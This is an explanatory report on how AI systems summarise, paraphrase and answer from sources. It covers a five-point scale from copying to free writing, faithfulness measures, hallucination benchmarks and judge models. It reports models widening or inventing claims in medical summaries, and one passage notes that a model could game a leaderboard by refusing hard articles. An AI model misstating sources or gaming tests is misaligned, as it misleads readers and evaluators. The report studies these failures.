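# Where selecting information ends and writing it begins in AI summaries, answers, paraphrases and translations

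## What do AI systems do when they pass on other people's information?

An AI summary is a short text that a computer program writes to convey the content of one or more longer texts. Search engines show them above their results, news sites put them at the top of articles, and chatbots write them on request. The same programs also paraphrase and translate text. People who want to know what someone else wrote or found read the program's output, often instead of the original.

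People already have settled expectations of go-betweens. They don't hold a librarian responsible for the contents of a book she hands over, but they expect a journalist who writes about the book to describe it accurately. AI systems do both kinds of work, sometimes within one paragraph, and it is hard to tell where one ends and the other begins. In this report, the *source* is the text or texts that a system receives or retrieves and should convey in its output. *Selection* means choosing, ordering or leaving out source material without changing its words. *Transformation* covers any change between source and output, from trimming to free rewriting. The *provider* is the company that offers the system to the public.

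### One passage, five operations

Take an invented passage from a local newspaper:

> The council voted 7 to 4 on Tuesday to close Mill Lane library in June. It expects to save £90,000 a year. Councillor A. Brook, who voted against, said the closure "will cost more than it saves".

A search engine can rank this article above others and show its first sentence under the link. The reporter wrote every word of that sentence, and the engine only selected it. The selection still affects what the reader learns, because she won't see Brook's objection unless she opens the article.

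A summariser might produce the sentence "The council will close Mill Lane library in June to save £90,000 a year." Nearly all of these words come from the article. But the article gives only an expected saving and no reason for the closure, and the word "to" presents the saving as the motive.

Now suppose someone asks a search engine whether she can still borrow books at Mill Lane in July. The system fetches the article, and perhaps the library service's page of branches, and a language model writes, "No. Mill Lane closes in June. The nearest branch is Station Road." This is a retrieval-augmented answer, which a model writes after a search step has given it relevant documents. Neither page contained the word "no" or presented the closure and the other branch together.

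A paraphrase keeps the length and changes the wording: "Councillors decided on Tuesday, by seven votes to four, to shut the Mill Lane branch in June." A French translation changes the wording completely and also has to call Brook either *le conseiller* or *la conseillère*, a choice the English left open.

So the amount of new wording is a poor guide to the amount of new content. The translation replaces almost every word but may change only Brook's sex, while the summary changes the claim even though it keeps the reporter's vocabulary. Researchers call an output *extractive* if it consists of passages copied from the source and *abstractive* if it conveys the source in new words. These terms describe the wording and don't indicate whether the content has changed.

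### How a language model writes from a source

A language model can do everything in the list above except rank the pages, which is the search software's job. It works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. The program first cuts its input into tokens: the instruction, the source, and whatever else the provider has added. From these the model computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The program picks one, usually from among the likeliest, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the computation again on the longer text. It stops when it picks a marker that ends the output. In symbols, with x for the input and y₁ to yₙ for the output tokens:

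P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each factor on the right comes from one run of the model. If the output so far is "The council will close Mill Lane library in", the word "June" gets a high probability, mainly because it appears in the source. "July" and "the" also get a little probability.

The probabilities depend on the input and on training, in which the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token in a vast body of text more probable. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) described a summariser built on GPT, an early model from OpenAI. They first trained it further on one-sentence summaries by BBC journalists. The model then received a document followed by the prompt "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), and continued from there. The researchers pointed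 out that this kind of training makes the words of the example summaries more probable but does not necessarily reward a model for staying with the document. A fluent sentence with the wrong name can still score quite well. Developers of current models add further rounds of training on ratings and checks of whole answers, which change the probabilities but not the token-by-token procedure.

AI systems produce word-for-word quotations by the same procedure. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) examines how copying works in four openly available models, small by today's standards. It focuses on attention heads, components that carry information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. Some of these, called token induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. If "waxwing"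 has appeared as *w*, *ax*, *wing*, and the model has just produced *w* again, these heads raise the probability of *ax*. Others, called concept induction heads, draw on the end of a word, where the model tends to store the word's meaning. The model relies on these heads for translation and synonyms.

The researchers then disabled heads by replacing their activity with an average value. With the 32 strongest token induction heads disabled, Meta's Llama-2-7b could no longer repeat a sentence from Nabokov's *Pale Fire* exactly and paraphrased it instead. It changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines" and left out the phrase "not without pleasure". Another model, told to copy a short piece of code, wrote different code for the same task.

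The experiments suggest that the two sets of components do not correspond to selecting and writing. Llama-2-7b could copy a list of ordinary English words with either set disabled, so the same verbatim output can come about by either route. Two of the other models behaved much the same way, and the results for the fourth were less clear. Like the rest of the model, the token heads make a particular next token more likely rather than pasting text into the output.

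Even a system with a built-in way to copy words from its source can make a claim that the source doesn't. One of the older systems that Maynez and colleagues tested, the pointer-generator network, could either produce a word from its vocabulary or copy one from the source. From an article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London, it produced a sentence in which "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" was the new mayor. The article mentions UKIP, Goldsmith and the mayoralty, but it doesn't contain the name "Nigel" or the claim in that sentence.

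A provider can use ordinary software to copy a passage from a web page and display it, in which case the words are certain to be the page's own. That is no longer certain when a language model generates the text, and nothing in the process marks a sentence as quoted or new. The only way to find out is to compare the output with the source. Whether reworded text makes a new statement is a matter of degree, and there are formal scales for this.

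### Faithfulness and factual accuracy

An output is *faithful* if the source supports everything in it. It is *factually accurate* if it is true of the world, whether or not the source supports it. A statement that the source does not support is an *unsupported statement*, which much of the literature calls a hallucination. Maynez and colleagues do not count paraphrases, or anything a reader could infer from the document, as unsupported.

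Either property can occur without the other. Suppose the newspaper miscounted and the vote on Mill Lane was really 6 to 5. A summary that gives 7 to 4 is faithful and false: the reporter made the mistake and the summariser passed it on intact. The reverse happened with the article about Goldsmith. The GPT-based summariser placed the contest in the "2016 London mayoral election", though the article nowhere mentions the year. The year is correct. The model had evidently picked it up in training, so this detail is true and unsupported. (The rest of the sentence was worse, with a Conservative MP named "Zac Goldwin", who does not exist, trying to become Labour's candidate.)

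Some unsupported statements contradict the source, while others add claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) illustrates both with an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary in which the regulator rejected the vaccine contradicts the article, whereas one which adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine cannot be checked against it. Contradictions also occur in live products. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) recounts one that a University of Washington research centre noticed. A Google AI result cited a study as showing higher risks of infection and haemorrhage in women who had had an abortion, but the study had found those risks in women who had opted out of one.

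Researchers disagree about whether true additions are acceptable. Maynez and colleagues would accept them where they improve the summary. People draw on what they know when they summarise, and Maynez and colleagues note that the BBC journalist's own summary of the Goldsmith article also supplied the year. But most of the additions in their sample of summaries from around 2020 were wrong, and even a correct addition gives a false picture of the article to a reader who wants to know what it contains.

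### From copied lines to written answers

For decades search engines mostly selected existing text. Google showed a line or two from each page under its link, and later added the featured snippet, a longer extract in a box above the links. It still uses featured snippets alongside its newer AI Overviews, and *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) examines both on questions about baby care and pregnancy. Many early automatic summarisers also selected text, by joining whole sentences taken from the original. But a sentence copied from the body of an article rarely makes a good introduction, so a person or a program has to write one. The collection that Maynez and colleagues used pairs 226,711 BBC articles with introductions of this kind, each a single sentence.

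Google's AI Overviews brought written summaries to ordinary search. One of Google's Gemini models writes each Overview from retrieved web pages, and it appears with links above the other results. Aral and colleagues ran identical queries around the world and found Overviews in 7 countries in 2024 and 229 in 2025. They describe the change as one from "navigation", in which people choose among sources, to "synthesis", in which they read a single answer. AI Mode goes further by breaking one question into many searches, writing one reply and taking follow-up questions (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining AI Mode*). Google has since joined the two into a single search experience, according to its chief executive (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*).

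In the United States, 77% of adults see AI summaries in search results at least sometimes (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*), up from 65% in a 2025 survey (Pew Research Center, *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*). Fewer read them. In February 2026, 60% said they did, 30% said they did not and the rest were unsure (Pew Research Center, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). In Britain, the communications regulator, Ofcom, reported in December 2025 that 53% of adults often saw AI summaries in search, mostly without having looked for them. Summaries of news articles are less common. Across nine countries, an average of 20% of respondents had seen one in bullet points in the previous week (Simon, 2026, *AI is becoming an information gateway*). Google reported in May 2026 that AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly users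 and AI Mode over 1 billion (Pichai, 2026, *I/O 2026*). Many people presumably use both, so the two figures cannot be added to get a total.

No single percentage describes how often searches bring up a summary, because it depends heavily on what people type. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, issued 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and got an Overview for 13.7% of them. The figure was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest, which implies that fewer than one in ten of the queries were questions. Someone who types full questions therefore sees far more generated prose than someone who types a couple of keywords. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) reports that Google returned an Overview for 97% of a different set of about 500 English queries, and that Baidu, the Chinese search engine, returned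 its equivalent for 82% of the Chinese queries.

Few of these readers compare the text with its source to see whether it is faithful. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found, in searches from March 2025, that people who got an Overview were less likely to click on a result and more likely to end their session there. In the six countries covered by the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a third of people said they consistently clicked through from AI answers to the sources, and 28% said they rarely or never did. According to The Decoder, Google has nevertheless argued in a legal dispute that people can check the sources themselves. If people can check but mostly don't, the provider is an obvious candidate to be held responsible for the text's faithfulness when a model has written a new claim, but a much less obvious one when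 the system has only displayed someone else's sentence.

A second question is whose influence it is when an AI summary changes a reader's beliefs. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages on debated health topics. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, some had one that stressed harms, and some had none. Compared with people who saw no summary, those who saw one shifted their attitudes towards its slant. But the study didn't test whether reading a source with the same slant would have shifted attitudes just as far. The influence may therefore have been largely the source's, or the AI's condensing and rewording may have added to it.

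## At what point does reworded text say something new?

Suppose someone asks an AI system about a new migraine drug, and the system finds this invented report of a small trial:

> The 40 adults who took the drug for 12 weeks had fewer migraines than the 40 who took a placebo. The researchers saw no serious side effects.

If the system answers that the drug is safe and effective, it goes well beyond the report. A scale for such changes has to track meaning as well as wording. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) proposed a five-point scale that runs from search engines, which show passages from web pages, to chatbots that write freely and cite nothing.

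### Five points between copying and free writing

The scale relies on *entailment*. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The order matters, since "40 adults took the drug" entails "some adults took the drug", but not the reverse. People who work on language technology usually require only that a typical reader of the first text would conclude that the second is most likely true. Worledge and colleagues trained their annotators to check whether they could truthfully put "According to the source" in front of a statement.

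Placing an answer on the scale starts with dividing it into units, usually sentences. Each unit *u* has a set *Q* of quotations from the source, interpreted in their original context. In the table, Q ⇒ u means that the quotations entail the unit, and Q ⇔ u means that they entail each other.

| Point | Condition | The drug trial |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | u is itself a quotation | The two sentences of the report, as they stand |
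| Quoted | Q ⇔ u, and u contains every quotation in quotation marks | According to the report, "the 40 adults who took the drug for 12 weeks had fewer migraines than the 40 who took a placebo" and "the researchers saw no serious side effects". |
| Paraphrased | Q ⇔ u | Forty adults on a 12-week course of the drug got migraines less often than forty on a placebo, and the investigators noticed no major adverse reactions. |
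| Entailed | Q ⇒ u | People who took the drug in the trial had fewer migraines than those on a placebo, and the researchers saw no serious side effects. |
| Abstractive | Q ⇒ the cited claims in u, if there are any; u may contain other claims | The drug is safe and effective. |

A paraphrase may change every word but has to keep all the information, including the 12 weeks. A sentence that condenses its source can't meet this condition, and ordinary usage is less strict. The definitions draw on *Annotating and analyzing the interactions between meaning relations* (Gold, Kovatchev and Zesch, 2019), which found that paraphrase and two-way entailment did not match in 520 annotated pairs of sentences. Presumably people will call two sentences paraphrases even when one has a detail that the other lacks.

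At the entailed point, a system may drop details and also draw conclusions. One test question asked whether the directors of two films, *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division*, come from the same country. The quoted answer consisted of four quotations about the films and their directors, and the reader had to work out the answer from them. The entailed answer began with "No" and explained that one director was Argentine and the other British. That comparison follows from the quotations, though none of them contained it. So a system can make a statement that appears in none of its sources and still be faithful to them, as with the "No" about borrowing books at Mill Lane.

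The last point is called "abstractive", which is a little confusing because the word otherwise covers any text written in new words. Here it means that a sentence may contain claims for which the answer cites nothing. Such claims can be true and useful. One question was who plays Jack's mother in the sitcom *30 Rock*. The quoted answer described the role but referred to the actress only as "she", while the abstractive version gave her name, Elaine Stritch. Her name was not in the quotation, but it was in the pages the system had retrieved.

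An exact quotation can also lose its context. One system answered a question about the right to property in India with the quotation "Right to property is legal right but not a Fundamental Right". The quotation came from an exam-preparation page, where students had to mark the statement as correct or incorrect. The definitions therefore require quotations to keep their original meaning. Worledge and colleagues found only three cases of lost context among 1,383 citations in quoted answers.

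### Where the drug becomes safe

In the drug example, the first unsupported claim can appear before the word "safe" does. Cutting only "the researchers saw" from the entailed sentence in the table leaves this: "People who took the drug in the trial had fewer migraines than those on a placebo, and no serious side effects." The second half is now about what happened to the patients, whereas the report describes what the researchers saw. If the researchers had barely looked for side effects, the report would still be true but the shorter sentence might be false.

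Strictly, then, the report does not entail it. Many readers would accept it on the looser test, because a remark about side effects suggests that somebody checked for them. The boundary between the entailed and abstractive points shifts a little depending on how strictly a person applies it.

"The drug is safe" fails either test. It extends the claim from 40 people over 12 weeks to anyone who takes the drug, for any length of time. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, gives a rule of thumb. If none of *n* participants had a particular side effect, and *n* is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/n. (If the probability is *p*, the chance of seeing no case among *n* people is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to about 5% when p = 3/n.) For 40 people the limit is 7.5%. Even if the researchers looked carefully, the trial cannot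 rule out a serious side effect in about one patient in 13. "Effective" is also a problem, because the report doesn't include the size of the difference or whether chance could explain it.

AI systems have taken the same steps with real trials. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) quotes an abstract which concluded that a procedure for restoring blood flow to the leg "was safe and could be performed successfully" in patients who had no conventional options left. The chatbot DeepSeek turned this into "a safe and effective treatment option". It kept "safe" from the abstract, but added "effective" and moved the finding into the present tense. In another case, a trial found that two weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide beat a placebo in controlling young people's blood sugar over 26 weeks. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B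 called the drug effective and safe, though the conclusion it was summarising didn't mention safety.

Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three ways a summary can widen a claim. It can replace a statement about particular participants with one about a whole category ("the drug helps people with migraine"), put a past result into the present tense, or turn a finding into advice. In March 2025 they gave six then-current models 100 medical abstracts and simply asked for summaries. The share of summaries containing a widened claim where the abstract had none ranged from 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 71% for LLaMA 3.3 70B. Across the whole study, telling models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a widened claim.

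These figures depend on a strict standard, under which a change of tense alone counts as a wider claim. In a summary of a coffee trial, for example, "did not result in" more irregular heartbeats became "does not significantly increase" them. Many readers would see no new claim there. Peters and Chin-Yee also didn't judge whether other evidence justified the wider claims, so some of them may be true.

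### Measuring the wording

Long before this, researchers had ways of measuring how far a summary departs from its source in wording, which a simple program can do. Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, collected 1.3 million news articles together with the short summaries that staff at 38 publications had written for search engines and social media. Their program goes through a summary from left to right and marks the longest runs of words that also occur in the article. *Coverage* is the share of the summary's words that fall within such runs. *Density* is the average length of the run that each word belongs to, so long copied passages count for more. If S is the summary, |S| its number of words and |f| the length of a run f, then

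coverage = (1/|S|) × Σ|f|

density = (1/|S|) × Σ|f|²

The sums include every copied run. "The drug is safe and effective" copies only "the drug" from the trial report, a run of two words. Coverage is 2/6, or 0.33, and density is 2²/6, or 0.67. A third measure, *compression*, divides the length of the source by the length of the summary, which gives 27/6, or 4.5. Researchers also count new word sequences, such as adjacent word pairs that don't appear in the source. Four of the five pairs in the example summary are new.

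The table applies these measures to four possible sentences about the trial.

| Sentence | Coverage | Density | New word pairs | Does the report support it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers saw no serious side effects. | 1 | 7 | 0% | Yes |
| The researchers saw serious side effects. | 1 | 3 | 20% | No, it contradicts the report |
| Investigators noticed zero major adverse reactions. | 0 | 0 | 100% | Yes |
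| The drug is safe and effective. | 0.33 | 0.67 | 80% | No |

Deleting "no" reverses the finding but leaves coverage at its maximum. Density falls and one new word pair appears ("saw serious"), although a harmless cut in the middle of the sentence could have had the same effect. The third sentence keeps the meaning but shares no words with the report, and it scores worse on every measure than "The drug is safe and effective".

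Grusky and colleagues knew that copied words in a new order can convey ideas absent from the article, much as in the sentence about "Nigel Goldsmith". Shared single words are a particularly weak sign of copying. In every collection of legal summaries examined in *LexSumm and LexT5* (2024), more than 80% of the words also occurred in the source, but a smaller share of the word pairs did. The writers had kept the legal vocabulary and used it in new sentences.

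Still, in older systems, summaries that reworded more were less faithful on average. *FEQA* (2020) sorted summary sentences by how much they copied, from whole sentences through fragments to individual words, and found more factual errors as copying decreased. Systems that seemed more faithful might therefore just have been copying more. *Faithful or Extractive?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2021) tested this by comparing systems with a control that copied to the same degree. Neither a standard system nor the then-recent methods for improving faithfulness were consistently more faithful than the control. The researchers then trained a program to choose, for each document, a summary that was both faithful and heavily reworded. On two collections of documents, human judges found its choices more faithful than the standard system's summaries, even though they contained more new wording.

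### What people gained and lost

Worledge and colleagues built a system for each of the five points on their scale, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4, to learn what people think of the answers. The extractive system displayed passages of about 1,000 characters. For the quoted answers, GPT-4 joined quotations from those passages with as few words of its own as possible. It then revised each quoted answer in three ways: rewording it, making it more concise, and adding information.

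Two other systems handled citations differently. In one, GPT-4 answered without sources, and Google software then looked for supporting passages. The other was Google's Gemini app, as of August and September 2024, with the feature that checks a response against the web.

The 480 questions came in four kinds: real Google searches, searches with a request to explain the answer to a third-grader, questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, and questions about health. Thirty-one paid annotators rated how fluent and useful each answer seemed, then checked its sentences against the cited passages while a timer ran.

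As answers went from extractive to abstractive, their perceived utility rose by as much as 200%, the proportion of properly cited sentences fell by as much as 50%, and people took up to three times as long to check a sentence. Perceived utility means how satisfying an answer seemed, since the annotators often couldn't judge whether it was correct. They rated it on a scale from 1 to 3, so the direction of the change is more informative than the percentage.

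Much of the gain in utility came from condensing. The quoted answers averaged 57 words and the paraphrases 60, but the entailed answers averaged only 33. For health questions and questions that combined several facts, rewording alone hardly helped, and people preferred answers that cut details or stated the conclusion. In explanations for children, however, the simpler vocabulary was itself an improvement.

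Most of the drop in properly cited sentences seems to come from something other than rewording. A sentence counted as properly cited only if its citations supported everything in it. About 90% of sentences in the quoted answers met this standard, compared with 89% in the paraphrases and 85% in the entailed answers. The figure was 76% when GPT-4 was instructed to add information, and 43% for the system that looked for citations after writing. Gemini had the lowest figure, 15%, and most of its failures were sentences without any citation. A missing citation makes a sentence harder to check, but it doesn't mean that no source supports it.

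There is more direct evidence that rewording made checking slower. Someone checking a quotation only has to make sure that it hasn't lost its context, whereas someone checking a reworded sentence has to compare its meaning with the passage. Paraphrasing alone added over 40% to the time. The threefold increase occurred in the system that found citations afterwards, which gave over three citations per cited sentence, compared with 1.2 in the quoted answers, so part of that increase came from having more to read.

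The labels also describe what GPT-4 had to do, and it didn't always succeed. One quotation described Enrique Dawi as an Argentine film director and screenwriter. The paraphrase added a small compliment by calling him "recognized for his contributions to Argentine cinema". In an entailed answer for third-graders, a source's remark that the Episcopal Church emphasises shared authority became "They work together to make sure everyone agrees", though churches with shared authority can disagree a great deal. Worledge and colleagues printed both examples to illustrate the benefits of rewording, and readers could easily miss such additions.

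### Newer models and exact quotations

These percentages no longer describe current products, because GPT-4 and the Gemini of 2024 are several generations old. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test of fourteen newer models. Each model had to answer 222 questions from four medical guidelines in its own words and support every claim with an exact quotation. The test did not compare the five points with one another.

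Most of the models attached exact quotations to their claims. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did so for 98.0% of its claims, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash for all of them. The quotations supported the whole claim much less often: 37.1% of the time for Claude Opus 5, 73.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 78.3% for the best performer, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Another model judged whether the quotations supported the claims, and it agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample of 70.

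In one typical case, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation it cited mentioned the aspirin, the dose and the purpose, but not the 12th week. Claude's sentence is abstractive on Worledge and colleagues' scale because it contains a claim the quotation doesn't support.

A claim that goes beyond its quotation may still be in the source. Zhang and colleagues had a model search for the missing support in the sections of the guidelines that each system had read. Counting what it found, the share of supported claims rose from 37.1% to 85.1% for Claude Opus 5 and to about 92% for several others. Most of the apparent additions were in the source, and the model had quoted too little of it. The remaining 15% for Claude Opus 5 may not all be invented, since the search covered only claims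 with partly sufficient quotations. A sentence's place on the scale thus depends on what it is compared with. The 12th week, for example, is not supported by the quotation but may be supported by the whole guideline.

A small minority of the failures strengthened a recommendation, extended advice to a wider group of patients, or presented an association as a cause, rather than adding a detail. Peters and Chin-Yee had counted similar changes. These could easily matter more to a patient than a missing date.

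Smaller models had trouble quoting accurately. Only 69.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations passed the check, which allowed formatting differences and omissions marked with dots. *VetScore* (2026), which tested answers to veterinary questions, found exact matches for 93% of the excerpts from Gemini 3.1 Pro, 80% from GPT-5.4 and 42% from Mistral Small 4. GPT-5.4 often shortened its excerpts with dots, and its match rate rose to 95% under a more lenient comparison.

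It is also unclear how much quotations and highlighting help people catch errors. *HoT* (2025) had models mark the facts they relied on, both in the question and in their reasoning. People then decided almost 25% faster whether an answer was right. They correctly judged about 84% of the right answers but only 55% of the wrong ones, which is little better than chance. These were reasoning problems rather than summaries, so the percentages may not carry over. But the results suggest that faster checking, which Worledge and colleagues treated as an advantage of quotation, isn't necessarily more accurate.

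A more cautious design has the model select text instead of rewriting it. *SafeLLM* (2026) tests this on organisations' internal documents and guidelines, with the model picking lines of the source by number. This was a robust alternative to free rewriting, particularly for step-by-step protocols. Other strategies in the comparison, which put more weight on safety, gave more precise answers but systematically left out relevant material.

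The five-point scale cannot measure such losses because it compares each sentence only with the quotations behind it. If the trial report had also mentioned that nine of the 40 people stopped taking the drug because of nausea, the first four answers in the table would stay at the same points on the scale, even though a patient reading them would not learn about this.

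## How often does a summary say what its source does not?

Most measurements of unsupported statements come from systems summarising a single known document, where a reader can check the summary against that document. Even in this simple setting, the rates published in 2025 range from under 1% of a model's summaries to over 70%. The measurements used different models, documents and checkers, and different definitions of "unsupported".

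### Contradictions and additions

Researchers often call an unsupported statement an intrinsic hallucination if it contradicts the source and an extrinsic one if it adds to the source. Maynez and colleagues, who introduced the terms, defined them slightly differently, by where the material came from. For them, an intrinsic hallucination misuses terms from the document. For example, one system used words from the Goldsmith article to write "Former London mayoral candidate", which misrepresented the article. An extrinsic hallucination adds material from outside the document, such as the "Nigel" in "Nigel Goldsmith".

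But "Nigel" also contradicts the article, which calls the candidate Zac, so most later work would class it as a contradiction. *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* (2023) gives the example of an article about an earthquake in 2020. It counts a summary that dates the earthquake to 2015 as an intrinsic error, although that year comes from outside the article, and a summary that mentions a flood as an extrinsic one. The total number of unsupported statements is the same under either definition, but it makes little sense to compare counts of intrinsic errors between studies that define them differently.

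Additions are harder to check than contradictions, because a checker can confirm a contradiction from one passage but has to read the whole document to confirm that a claim appears nowhere in it. Some annotators also put additions that a reader would welcome in a separate class, which lowers the error rate they report.

### From claims to a rate

Suppose a system summarises the article about Mill Lane library like this: "The council voted 7 to 4 to close Mill Lane library in June to save £90,000 a year. Labour councillor A. Brook opposed the closure." A checker can split the summary into claims and look for each one in the article.

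| Claim | Does the article support it? |
|---|---|
| The council voted 7 to 4 to close the library. | Yes |
| The library will close in June. | Yes |
| The council is closing it to save £90,000 a year. | Doubtful: the article gives an expected saving but no motive |
| Councillor Brook opposed the closure. | Yes |
| Brook belongs to Labour. | No |

A lenient checker finds one of the five claims unsupported, and a strict checker finds two. The rate also depends on how the summary is split into claims. Counting the seven votes in favour and the four against as separate claims makes six claims and lowers the rate. If the third claim is reworded as "The closure will save £90,000 a year", it no longer suggests a motive, so the motive is never checked.

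Many tests report a rate per summary instead, and count a summary as a failure if anything in it lacks support. This gives much higher numbers. If 1% of claims are unsupported and the errors occur independently, the chance that a summary with *n* claims contains at least one is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is 4.9% for five claims, 9.6% for ten and 33.1% for forty. In practice errors probably cluster, because a system that has confused two people early in a summary may go on confusing them. Take 100 summaries of ten claims each, with ten unsupported claims among them. If every error is in a different summary, 10% of the summaries fail. If all ten are in the same one, only 1% do. The rate per claim is 1% either way.

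### People, classifiers and judges

Human judgments are the standard for every other method, but readers disagree about cases like the council's motive and miss things in long documents. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) added mistakes to human labels and found that these made automatic detection worse.

A cheaper method uses an entailment model or a similar classifier, a program that scores how well the source supports the summary. Vectara, a vendor of AI software for businesses, sells a classifier called HHEM. Its scores run from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Such programs are fast, but they can miss subtle errors, and users can't tell from the score alone which claim is at fault.

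The third option is to give a large language model the source and the summary and ask it whether the source supports everything in the summary. In *HHEM 2.1*, a product announcement, Vectara objected that such judges are slow and expensive, and that a model judging the output of a similar model can create an "echo chamber". But researchers working with the company later introduced a language-model judge, FaithJudge, in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. FaithJudge is given a few summaries of an article that people have already marked, and then judges a new summary of the same article. On a set of difficult summaries, it agreed with human labels much better than classifiers or judges without examples did, according to the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025). However, people first have to mark some summaries of every article in the test. Chen and colleagues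 found that even a basic judge was competitive with specialised detectors, though all of them had plenty of room to improve.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives enough detail to work out how far judge models differ from human raters on FACTS Grounding, a test run by Google. Each task includes a document of up to 32,000 tokens, from fields such as law, medicine and finance, and an instruction to use only that document. Judge models then decide whether the document supports every claim in the answer. The researchers compared several judges with human ratings of 320 answers, of which people accepted 252 and rejected 68. The other figures in the table follow from the precision and recall published for each judge.

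| Checker | Answers accepted | Caught, of the 68 that people rejected | Wrongly rejected, of the 252 that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 79% | – | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (judge in 2024) | 96% | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-4o (judge in 2024) | 85% | 20 | 29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (judge in 2024) | 77% | 19 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (judge since 2025) | 77% | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5 (judge since 2025) | 64% | 46 | 69 |

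Gemini 2.5 Flash missed more than half of the bad answers, but it also wrongly rejected a similar number of good ones, so it accepted nearly the same share of answers as the human raters. A judge can therefore get the overall rate about right and still be unreliable on individual summaries.

### Rates for recent models

When Google DeepMind (2024) launched FACTS Grounding with 1,719 examples, the best model scored 83.6%. On the second version, from December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 74.2%. GPT-5 scored 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 62.1% and GPT-5.1 50.0%. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko.

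Google replaced the judges after the 2024 scores but kept the same documents and questions, so the lower scores a year later don't show that models became less faithful. On the 320 answers in the table, the three old judges accepted 86% on average and the two new ones accepted 70%. Human raters were in between, so the 2024 scores were probably too high and the later ones are probably somewhat too low.

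The judges also fail answers that don't properly address the request, because a model could otherwise avoid errors by writing almost nothing. For example, one reply to a question about why a company's revenue fell said only that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". That may be faithful to the financial report, but it doesn't explain why revenue fell. A score of 69% therefore doesn't mean that 31% of the answers contained unsupported claims.

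Vectara's figures rose for a different reason, a change in the test documents. In August 2025 the best models on its *Hallucination Leaderboard* had hallucination rates of 0.6% to 1.1% when summarizing short documents. That left little room to tell good models apart, and in November the company replaced its 1,000 articles with more than 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens. The lowest rate on the new set was 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were above 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro was 13.6%.

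Longer documents raise the rate partly because their summaries can be longer. Vectara allows a summary to be up to a fifth as long as the original, so a 500-word article gets at most 100 words and a 20,000-word article can get 4,000. A summary with more claims is more likely to include one that the source does not support, even if the error rate per claim stays the same. A long document also contains more names, dates and figures for the model to mix up. When Vectara divided its articles into ten groups by length, the rates generally increased from the shortest group to the longest.

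The texts are harder as well. About half count as highly complex, such as a manual on which pins on a chip determine how a device starts up. The simpler half includes a magazine-style piece about living with panic attacks. Models had consistently higher rates on the complex texts, but some of this increase could come from the detector, HHEM, which may also make more mistakes when the source is long or technical. Vectara also changed its instructions slightly, so the articles aren't the only thing that changed between the old and new rates.

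FACTS counts an unhelpful answer as a failure, whereas Vectara leaves out any article that a model declines to summarise. A model could therefore improve its Vectara rate by refusing the hardest articles, so Vectara publishes the share of articles each model summarised and listed only models that summarised at least 95%. This difference in scoring is one reason Gemini 3 Pro fails 31% of the time on FACTS and 13.6% on Vectara's test. FACTS includes questions and rewriting tasks as well as summaries.

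Newer models did not reliably do better on either test. Gemini 3 Pro scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro on FACTS, and GPT-5.1 scored far below GPT-5. Vectara's instructions forbid inference, which may lower the scores of models that reason at length about a text before summarising it. All these models now have successors, so the figures are best read as a record of late 2025 and early 2026.

### Widened scientific findings

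An automatic judge might well accept a summary that changes "the drug reduced migraines" to "the drug reduces migraines". In a 2025 study in *Royal Society Open Science*, Peters and Chin-Yee had people look for such changes. The researchers collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. The 200 abstracts came from leading medical journals and general ones such as *Nature* and *Science*.

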